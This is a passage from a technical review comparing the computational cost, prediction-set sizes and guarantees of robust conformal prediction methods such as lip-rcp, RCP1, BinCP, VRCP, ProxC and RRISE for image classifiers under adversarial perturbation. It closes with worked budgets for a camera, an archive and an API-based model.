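| BinCP | 150 or more | 150 or more | neither stage | many passes on every query |

Constant time at calibration matters mainly to someone who recalibrates often or answers few queries.

Constant time is of little use by itself, as the ordinary network shows. Suppose the radius is 0.02 and the logits of wrong labels lie about 5 below the ordinary threshold. To exclude those labels, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants has to stay below 250. For twenty layers, that is an average of about 1.3 per layer, and 2 per layer would be far too much. The network's constant can exceed 1, but it has to be small enough relative to the gaps between the logits, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

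### A threshold that also allows for drift

Some methods adjust only the threshold and so appear to need no extra computation at all. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, combine tampering with broader changes in the data. They allow every example to move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the examples to turn into anything whatsoever. Applied to the scores, this gives an exact formula for the worst-case quantile at level β:

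worst-case quantile at level β = (ordinary quantile at level β + ρ) + ε.

In the worst case, all scores rise by ε, and a share ρ of them moves from below the quantile to above it. The user compensates by taking a higher-ranked score from the sorted calibration scores and adding ε to it.

The dog example has nine calibration scores and a target of 80 per cent. Allowing for ρ = 0.1 moves the threshold from the eighth score, 0.55, to the ninth, 0.81. If tampering can also raise any score by 0.05, the threshold becomes 0.86. The tampered picture's scores for dog (0.57) and fox (0.54) are below this threshold, but its score for wolf (0.89) is above it. The share ρ must be less than α, which is 0.2 here, because otherwise the arbitrary examples alone could use up the whole permitted error.

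The ε in this formula is a change in the score, but an adversary changes the input. Aolaritei and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the score has a Lipschitz constant k, so that changing the input by ε changes the score by at most kε. They omit k from the notation for simplicity. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the method to safe planning, describes the added term as the largest change in score that a local perturbation can cause, so a user who wants a certificate has to know that number.

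A continuous score can fail the Lipschitz condition even when the data lie in a compact (closed and bounded) region, though Aolaritei and colleagues remark that the condition holds trivially in this case. For example, the square root is continuous between 0 and 1 but infinitely steep at 0. Even when a finite Lipschitz constant exists, as it does for a ReLU network, the user still needs a usable bound on it.

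With ρ = 0 and k = L_n × L_s, the rule is the same as lip-rcp's, so a lip-rcp user can also protect against a share ρ of arbitrary inputs by using a higher rank, with no extra passes. Someone who instead picks ε by judgement, in units of the score, gets valid coverage for score shifts of that size, but no guarantee for a given change to the input.

### Is lip-rcp the only constant-time method?

Massena and colleagues state that lip-rcp is the only method with constant-time calibration and inference. This is correct among the five methods in their table if VRCP uses a verifier such as CROWN.

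The claim isn't correct in general. RCP1 also takes one pass at each stage and works with any model that tolerates noise, though it appeared in the same month, June 2025, so Massena and colleagues could hardly have included it. VRCP with interval propagation is a less practical counterexample. A more general version of lip-rcp's threshold rule had already appeared in the Lévy–Prokhorov paper in February. The contribution of lip-rcp is a network for which the required constant is both known and small.

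Of the methods in the table above, only lip-rcp both gives useful sets with a single pass at each stage and guarantees, for each image, that tampering can't remove any label in the clean image's ordinary set. Users who need both have a reason to train a Lipschitz network. For others, RCP1 is easier to adopt if r/σ is small enough for the amount of labelled data they have.

Zargarbashi and colleagues make the opposite mistake in the single-sample paper, where they say that both verification and Lipschitz methods need only one forward pass per input. This is true of lip-rcp, but it is true of VRCP-C only at inference, and it isn't true of VRCP-I with CROWN even at inference.

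### ProxC: a cheap stand-in for the certificate

Two methods from 2026 reduce computation by relaxing the certificate or by training a network to predict it. Both certify single predictions, not conformal prediction sets, so the user gets no set of alternatives. Certification is a claim that tampering would not change the predicted label, but that label may still be wrong.

ProxC (proxy certificate), from Zargarbashi and colleagues, replaces most runs of the smoothing certificate with a simple check of the model's confidence. It works as follows:

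1. Run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred calibration images. These need no labels.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the model's confidence in the predicted label.
3. Find the lowest confidence cut-off at which the check would rarely approve an image that the full certificate rejects. With k such approvals among n images, (k + 1)/(n + 1) may be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).
4. For a new input, pick the label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies. Then run the model on one more noisy copy, and approve the label if the confidence is above the cut-off.

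The formula in step 3 lowers the permitted error to allow for tampering, as RCP1 does. With α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the permitted error falls from 5 to 2.7 per cent. This guarantees that, on average, the check approves a label changed by tampering for at most 5 per cent of inputs.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and these settings, ProxC certifies 56 per cent of images using 51 passes per image, while full smoothing certifies 70 per cent using 2,000. The share of images that are both certified and correctly classified falls less, from 56.1 per cent with full smoothing to 48.5 per cent with ProxC.

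The 5 per cent limit on false approvals is a share of all inputs, including those that ProxC rejects. If ProxC approves 56 per cent of inputs, up to 9 per cent of the approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. In the experiment, false approvals made up 2.3 per cent of all images, or about 4 per cent of the approved ones. The rate also varied by class. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, about 12 per cent of the approvals for cats and deer were false, compared with 4 per cent for ships. Smoothing's certificate holds for each image, apart from a small sampling error, so it does not have this weakness.

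ProxC falls further behind full smoothing at larger radii. At r = 0.5, it certifies 29 per cent of images, compared with 55 per cent for full smoothing. At r = 0.75, it certifies none, because the permitted share in step 3 is only 0.08 per cent. A share that small requires about 1,200 calibration images, and Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500. More computation during calibration helps, as it does for prediction sets. With a vision transformer and 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, a variant called ProxC-H certified 39 per cent of images at r = 0.75 and still needed one noisy pass for each new certification decision.

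A user can also run the full certificate whenever the quick check rejects an image. This certifies 72 per cent of images at r = 0.14, slightly more than smoothing alone, because the total includes the quick check's false approvals. The reported average is 829 passes per image, a 2.4-fold reduction, based on a rejection rate of 39.9 per cent. But the quick check certifies 56 per cent of images, which implies a rejection rate closer to 44 per cent and an average of about 907 passes, so the two figures may come from different calibration runs. At r = 0.5 the reduction is only 1.3-fold. Each rejected image takes about 2,000 passes, so the fallback doesn't run in constant time.

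Standard ProxC doesn't calibrate in constant time either, because step 1 draws many samples. A third variant, ProxC-A, takes constant time for both calibration and inference. It runs the model on one clean and one noisy copy of each calibration image. For each new input, it runs the model on one noisy copy and takes both the label and the confidence from that run. It limits how often it approves a label from the noisy copy that differs from the model's label for the clean input. On attacked CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.12, it certified 39 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for standard ProxC. For a user who needs one reliable label rather than a set, ProxC-A is the closest equivalent of RCP1.

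### RRISE: learning to predict the radius

Smoothing repeats its sampling for every input, even after processing thousands of similar ones. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the *surrogate*, to estimate from one unperturbed input what share of its noisy copies the original model would assign to each label. The training targets come from running the original model on many noisy copies of every training image. The surrogate starts as a copy of that model, and training changes only its final part.

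The surrogate's estimates may be too high, so the method corrects them with split conformal prediction. For each example in a held-out set, the user samples noisy copies and computes a lower confidence limit on the true share for the surrogate's chosen label. The surrogate's estimate minus this limit plays the part of the non-conformity score, and the usual rank formula gives a single offset δ. For a new input with an estimated top share of p, the certified radius is

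σ × Φ⁻¹(p − δ),

provided that p − δ is above one half. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.32. Without the offset it would be 0.41. Because every input gets the same offset, no radius can exceed 0.41 in this example, even if the surrogate outputs a share of 1.

Park and colleagues report that RRISE's certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, while using one pass per query instead of up to 10,000. The passes saved make up for the preparation after about 100,000 queries. This is plausible because TinyImageNet, one of their datasets, has 100,000 training images, and sampling the targets for each image takes about as many passes as certifying a query with ordinary smoothing. By the same reasoning, a training set of a million images would require about a million queries to make up for the preparation. RRISE takes constant time only at inference,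 because both the training targets and the offset require heavy sampling.

Park and colleagues prove that the radius is valid with a chosen probability, but only for an input from the same source as the calibration examples. A tampered input doesn't come from that source, so the proof doesn't cover it. Because the surrogate is an ordinary network, an adversary can search for an input on which it overstates the share. In addition, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, whose answer stays the same throughout the radius, while the deployed system returns the surrogate's answer, which might change. RRISE can therefore measure how robust the smoothed classifier is around clean inputs, but it doesn't certify the label that the system returns for a tampered one. ProxC does cover tampered inputs, on average, because it adds fresh noise that the adversary can't predict.

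## Measured run times, set sizes and a worked budget

Pass counts show which steps of a method take the most time, but estimating a budget also requires run times in seconds and prediction set sizes. The comparisons below use different networks, radii and hardware, and all come from researchers with a competing method of their own.

### lip-rcp against CAS on ImageNet

Massena and colleagues ran CAS and lip-rcp on ImageNet with a 90 per cent coverage target and an ℓ2 radius of 0.02. CAS used 1,024 noisy copies per image. The machine had two RTX 4090 graphics cards.

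| | CAS | lip-rcp | lip-rcp, fewer images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration + test images | 200 + 300 | 20,000 + 30,000 | 200 + 300 |
| Average set size | 1,000 | 111 | 118.5 |
| Coverage | 100% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Time per image | 7.920 s | 0.012 s | – |

CAS took 660 times as long and returned all 1,000 labels for every image. lip-rcp gave similar sets on 500 images, so the smaller number of images doesn't explain the size of CAS's sets.

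The set-up put CAS at a disadvantage, because the ResNet-50 had not been trained on noisy images and 1,024 copies are too few for CAS with 1,000 labels. If CAS corrects at test time and allows a total error probability of 1 per cent, the margin h is 0.079. With σ = 2r, as in this experiment, even a label that scores 1 on every noisy copy then gets a conservative score of only 0.82. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet images, so the threshold for 90 per cent coverage is probably above 0.82, in which case every label enters the prediction set.

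Noise training alone would probably not have helped. CAS also returned all 1,000 labels at this target when Zargarbashi and Bojchevski ran it with 2,000 copies and a noise-trained ResNet-50. BinCP would have been a more informative baseline.

The times also depend on how each program runs. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that a ResNet model on an H100 took 2 hours and 52 minutes to process 50,000 ImageNet images with 1,000 noisy copies each. That is 0.21 milliseconds per pass, or 0.21 seconds for 1,024 passes. An RTX 4090 is slower than an H100, but probably not 37 times slower, so much of the 7.92 seconds must be spent on something other than forward passes. Computing a thousand bounds at the CAS paper's rate of 3 milliseconds each would take 3 seconds, and applying the correction at calibration time would remove that computation from inference.

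lip-rcp's 12 milliseconds are also long for a single pass, nearly 60 times as long as the ResNet pass on the H100. The figure may include loading the images or running them in small batches. The ratio of 660 therefore describes two particular programs, and better implementations could move it a long way in either direction.

### Times and set sizes on smaller images

Massena and colleagues also timed calibration and inference separately on CIFAR-10, using 4,750 images at each stage and 1,024 noisy copies of each image for the smoothing methods. They plot the times but don't tabulate them, and report that lip-rcp takes hardly longer than ordinary conformal prediction. This is expected from the pass counts, since lip-rcp needs 4,750 passes at each stage and a smoothing method needs 4.9 million.

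The chart shows two versions of CAS, one of which uses the CAS bounds only at calibration. At 3 milliseconds per bound, correcting at test time would take 2 minutes and 22 seconds for 47,500 bounds, compared with 14 seconds for the 4,750 bounds needed to correct at calibration.

The next table brings together CIFAR-10 set sizes from several papers. All have a 90 per cent target and an ℓ2 radius.

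| Method | Network | Radius | Passes per test image | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRCP-I | small, ordinary training | 0.03 | verifier run | 4.45 |
| VRCP-C | small, ordinary training | 0.03 | 1 | 5.02 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | small, ordinary training | 0.03 | 1,024 | 8.36 |
| lip-rcp | Lipschitz-constrained, 25 million parameters | 0.03 | 1 | 1.72 |
| RCP1 | ResNet, noise-trained | 0.06 | 1 | 2.16 |
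| BinCP | ResNet, noise-trained | 0.12 | 2,000 | 1.67 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | noise-trained | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1.95 |

BinCP gives slightly smaller sets than lip-rcp at four times the radius, but it takes 2,000 passes. Like lip-rcp, RCP1 takes a single pass. It covers twice the radius, but its sets contain 0.44 more labels. The two rows for RSCP+ differ in how the network was trained. With noise training, the method certifies four times the radius with sets less than a quarter of the size.

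Jeary and colleagues compared VRCP with RSCP+ over 50 random splits of the data and gave 95 per cent confidence intervals. On CIFAR-100, RSCP+ with PTT averaged 26.4 ± 9.7 labels, and VRCP-I averaged 22.5. On TinyImageNet, RSCP+ averaged 90.6 ± 20.1, and VRCP-I averaged 72.5. Both VRCP-I averages lie inside the RSCP+ intervals, so only the CIFAR-10 result clearly favours verification.

The wide intervals come from splits on which PTT fails. Jeary and colleagues report that RSCP+ makes reasonable predictions on some splits and returns every label on others. If every split falls into one of these two groups, the published averages and intervals imply roughly the following:

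| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits on which RSCP+ returns every label | 37 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| RSCP+ set size on the other splits | 3.7 | 10 | 44 |
| VRCP-I set size | 4.5 | 22.5 | 72.5 |

When PTT works, RSCP+ probably gives smaller sets than VRCP-I on all three benchmarks, even with networks trained without noise. A user can try several hold-out samples for PTT on spare labelled images, then calibrate once on images that played no part in the choice. Redrawing the split until the sets look small voids the guarantee, because the calibration set is then chosen by its result.

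### RCP1 at the radii of VRCP and lip-rcp

Zargarbashi and colleagues compare RCP1 with the CIFAR-10 results in the VRCP and lip-rcp papers, at 90 and 95 per cent coverage. RCP1's sets were smaller, but it ran on a denoiser followed by a vision transformer that classifies 97.9 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 76.5 per cent for the VRCP network.

At such small radii, the differences in set size come mostly from the networks. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.02, RCP1 raises the nominal coverage level from 90 to only 91.3 per cent, so its sets are almost as small as the network's ordinary sets on noisy images. With the ResNet, RCP1's sets at r = 0.06 were larger than lip-rcp's at r = 0.03.

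Being able to use a strong pretrained model is still an advantage over VRCP and lip-rcp. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski make a similar comparison for BinCP and report sets half the size of VRCP's at the same small radius, though that result also depends partly on the network.

RCP1 has a clearer advantage in the published ImageNet figures. Its sets on the ResNet model averaged 14 labels at r = 0.06, against lip-rcp's 111 at r = 0.02. Even at r = 0.5, 25 times lip-rcp's radius, they averaged 98. Lip-rcp's sets are probably large partly because of its network, since other Lipschitz networks of the period classified only about half of ImageNet images correctly. The larger LipNeXt networks might narrow the gap. RCP1's smaller sets come with a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over the noise.

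Every group here had a method to promote, so findings that go against a group's own interest deserve extra weight. Two people who helped design CAS wrote the paper that reports its failure on ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues likewise report that BinCP beats RCP1 when it can run enough copies, and that RCP1's sets vary more.

### A budget for one million ImageNet images

Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that an H100 takes 33 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet images with one noisy copy each, and 71 minutes with 128 copies each. They base these estimates on a run of their larger pipeline on 5,000 images with 300 copies each, which took 13 hours and 52 minutes, or 33.3 milliseconds per pass. The next table scales this time per pass and the ResNet figure to one million images on one H100.

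| Noisy copies per image | Denoiser + transformer | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 hours | 3.4 minutes |
| 64 | 25 days | 3.7 hours |
| 128 | 49 days | 7.3 hours |
| 256 | 99 days | 15 hours |
| 2,000 | 2.1 years | 4.8 days |

The larger pipeline needs 1,184 processor-hours with 128 copies and 9.2 with one copy. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, the runs cost about $2,370 and $18, respectively.

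The choice of model matters as much as the number of copies. One pass through the larger pipeline takes as long as 161 passes through the ResNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues write that RCP1 on a larger model has much less overhead than BinCP on a ResNet. For ImageNet, their run times support this only if BinCP uses many more than 161 copies. With 128 copies on the ResNet, BinCP would finish the million images in 7.3 hours, sooner than RCP1 on the larger pipeline.

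Denoising probably takes much of the larger pipeline's run time, since the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million. A user who can fine-tune the classifier on noisy images may be able to leave out the denoiser.

The cost formula adds calibration and preparation to these figures. Calibrating on 1,000 images takes 33 seconds with one copy and 71 minutes with 128, which is negligible here. Front-loaded calibration takes much longer. Running 2,000 copies of each of 1,000 images through the larger pipeline takes 18.5 hours, twice as long as running each of the million test images once. Together, these two steps take 28 hours, still far less than the 49 days.

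At 12 milliseconds per image, lip-rcp would take 3.3 hours to process a million images on Massena and colleagues' machine. CAS would take 92 days at its measured speed. lip-rcp's total must also include training. LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100s, or 1.2 processor-hours, so eight epochs use about as much processor time as RCP1 needs for a million images on the larger pipeline. Training could account for most of the processor time for a single batch, but a user who serves many millions of queries with one network can spread the training time across them.

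There is no ImageNet figure for VRCP. At the speed Jeary and colleagues measured on their small TinyImageNet network, VRCP-I would take 2.3 days for a million images. VRCP-C would spend 15 minutes verifying 4,500 calibration images and then run one pass per image.

These are estimates of processor time for the model alone. They leave out image loading, idle processors and failed runs, and they assume that time grows in proportion to the number of passes. A trial with 1,000 of one's own images takes little processor time and would show how far off the estimates are.

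### Five questions, in order

It is best to decide what the guarantee must cover before comparing speeds, because that decision rules out some methods however fast they are.

1. *Which norm and radius?* Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, in steps of 1/255 as in an ordinary image file. An ℓ2 radius of 0.02 lets an adversary change 26 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by one step each. A radius of 0.25 allows about 4,060 such changes. Changing every value by one step takes a radius of 1.52, and RCP1 with σ = 0.5 already returns every ImageNet label at a radius of 1. For ℓ∞ perturbations of useful size, verification is the main option.
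2. *What access is there to the model?* VRCP and lip-rcp need the weights. Smoothing methods need only the outputs.
3. *Can the user retrain it?* lip-rcp practically requires it. Smoothing needs a model that tolerates noise, or a denoiser in front of it. VRCP works with an ordinary network as long as it is small.
4. *How many calibration examples and test inputs will there be?* Many queries per calibration favour VRCP-C over VRCP-I and make front-loaded sampling worthwhile. RCP1 needs more labelled examples as r/σ grows.
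5. *Are random sets acceptable?* If the same image must always give the same set, that leaves VRCP and lip-rcp. BinCP's sets vary much less than RCP1's, but they still vary.

#### A camera with a latency limit

Consider a camera that has to recognise ten kinds of object at 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame.

The team fears that someone might alter the video signal slightly, and chooses an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. None of these methods would help against stickers on the objects themselves, because a sticker changes many pixels by a lot. The team owns the weights and can retrain. The camera processes 2.6 million frames a day, so even a day of heavy calibration would be acceptable.

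That leaves methods with one or a few passes per frame. The large denoising pipeline is too slow, since it takes 33 milliseconds per image even on an H100 processing large batches. BinCP with 150 copies on the ResNet would take 31 milliseconds per image under the same conditions, and a processor small enough for a camera would be much slower.

RCP1 on a small noise-trained network would fit the budget, but its sets could change between almost identical frames. If a label in the set triggers an alarm or a brake, the team probably can't accept that. lip-rcp gives stable sets, so it is the first method to try. Massena and colleagues designed it with real-time embedded systems in mind, though they timed it on desktop graphics cards. Their experiments with robust sets stop at a radius of 0.03, so the team itself has to measure the set size at 0.25. This takes little work once the network exists,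 because changing the radius only changes the shift.

If those sets are too large, front-loaded sampling with about five copies per frame is a reasonable fallback. VRCP-C would also take one pass per frame, but its CIFAR-10 sets already contained five of the ten labels at a radius of 0.03.

#### An offline batch

An archive wants to label a million photographs using a thousand categories, and people will pick the right label from each photograph's prediction set. It chooses an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. It has the weights of a large pretrained transformer but doesn't want to train anything, so it can't use verification or Lipschitz bounds.

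At σ = 0.5, 1,000 labelled photographs are far more calibration data than RCP1 needs. The randomness of the sets is not a problem here, because the archive computes each set once and stores it. The condition that the adversary can't know the noise also holds, provided the archive draws the noise after receiving the photographs.

RCP1 takes 9.2 hours on the larger pipeline, but smaller sets may justify more computation. BinCP with 256 copies adds 8.5 seconds of processor time per photograph, which costs 0.47 cents at 2 dollars an hour. If a reviewer earns 20 dollars an hour and spends one second on each label, each label costs 0.56 cents, so BinCP must remove at least 0.85 labels from the average set to pay for itself. On ImageNet, BinCP matches RCP1's set size with 64 to 128 copies, so it should produce smaller sets with 256. A trial on a few hundred photographs would show how much smaller.

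The archive could also run RCP1 on every photograph, then use BinCP only on those whose sets contain more than ten labels. The two methods' error rates can add up when the archive chooses between their results, so if each runs at 95 per cent coverage, the combined procedure misses the true label at most 10 per cent of the time. The higher target makes both methods' sets larger, which reduces the saving.

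#### A model behind an API

A company uses a classifier that it can access only through a provider's API, and it pays for each call. It expects 100,000 queries and has 1,000 labelled examples.

Without the weights, the company can use only smoothing, so it should choose an ℓ2 or ℓ1 radius. Because it also can't retrain the model, it has to test how well the model performs on noisy images, and may need to run a denoiser on its own hardware before sending each image. Rounding the noisy image to fit an ordinary file is harmless if the company does it at both calibration and inference, because the rounding then counts as part of the model.

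The next table shows the number of calls for three arrangements, assuming a price of $1 per thousand calls and a limit of 100 calls per second.

| Method | Calls in total | Price | Time at the limit | Calls to recalibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP1 | 101,000 | 101 dollars | 17 minutes | 1,000 |
| Front-loaded, 2,000 copies then 1 | 2.1 million | 2,100 dollars | 5.8 hours | 2 million |
| BinCP, 150 copies | 15.2 million | 15,150 dollars | 42 hours | 150,000 |

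The last column matters because the provider may replace the model at any time, and the company then has to recalibrate. With weekly updates, front-loaded sampling would cost 2,000 dollars every week, before the first query. RCP1 is the natural choice if r/σ is small and the company can accept sets that vary.

Some APIs return only the most likely label, without probabilities. Each label then scores either 0 or 1, which makes RCP1 nearly useless. At r/σ = 0.5 and 90 per cent coverage, RCP1 returns every label unless the model correctly labels about 96 per cent of the noisy calibration images. BinCP still works, because the company can calibrate the required share p directly, using the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each label.

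### Checking a speed claim

A reader can test a published speed-up with four checks:

- *Set size at the same radius.* The two methods should have the same norm, radius and coverage target, and give sets of similar size. lip-rcp's 660-fold advantage over CAS fails this check, because a program can return all 1,000 labels without running the model at all. RCP1's saving over BinCP on ImageNet passes it at roughly 64- to 128-fold, since that is how many copies BinCP needs for sets of the same size.
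- *Preparation cost.* Training, fitting a transformation and labelling extra examples all belong in the total, divided by the number of queries that they will serve. A method that is fast per query may still lose on a single batch.
- *Passes per input.* Multiplying the number of passes by a plausible time per pass gives a figure to compare with the reported time. If the reported time is much longer, as it was for CAS on ImageNet, something other than the model is slow. If it is much shorter, the clock probably started after the model had run.
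- *Hardware.* The processor, the batch size and the network should match. It also matters whether the authors measured every figure or scaled some of them, as in the H100 comparison. Times from large batches show what a job costs, but a user with a deadline needs the time for a single image on the device that will run it.
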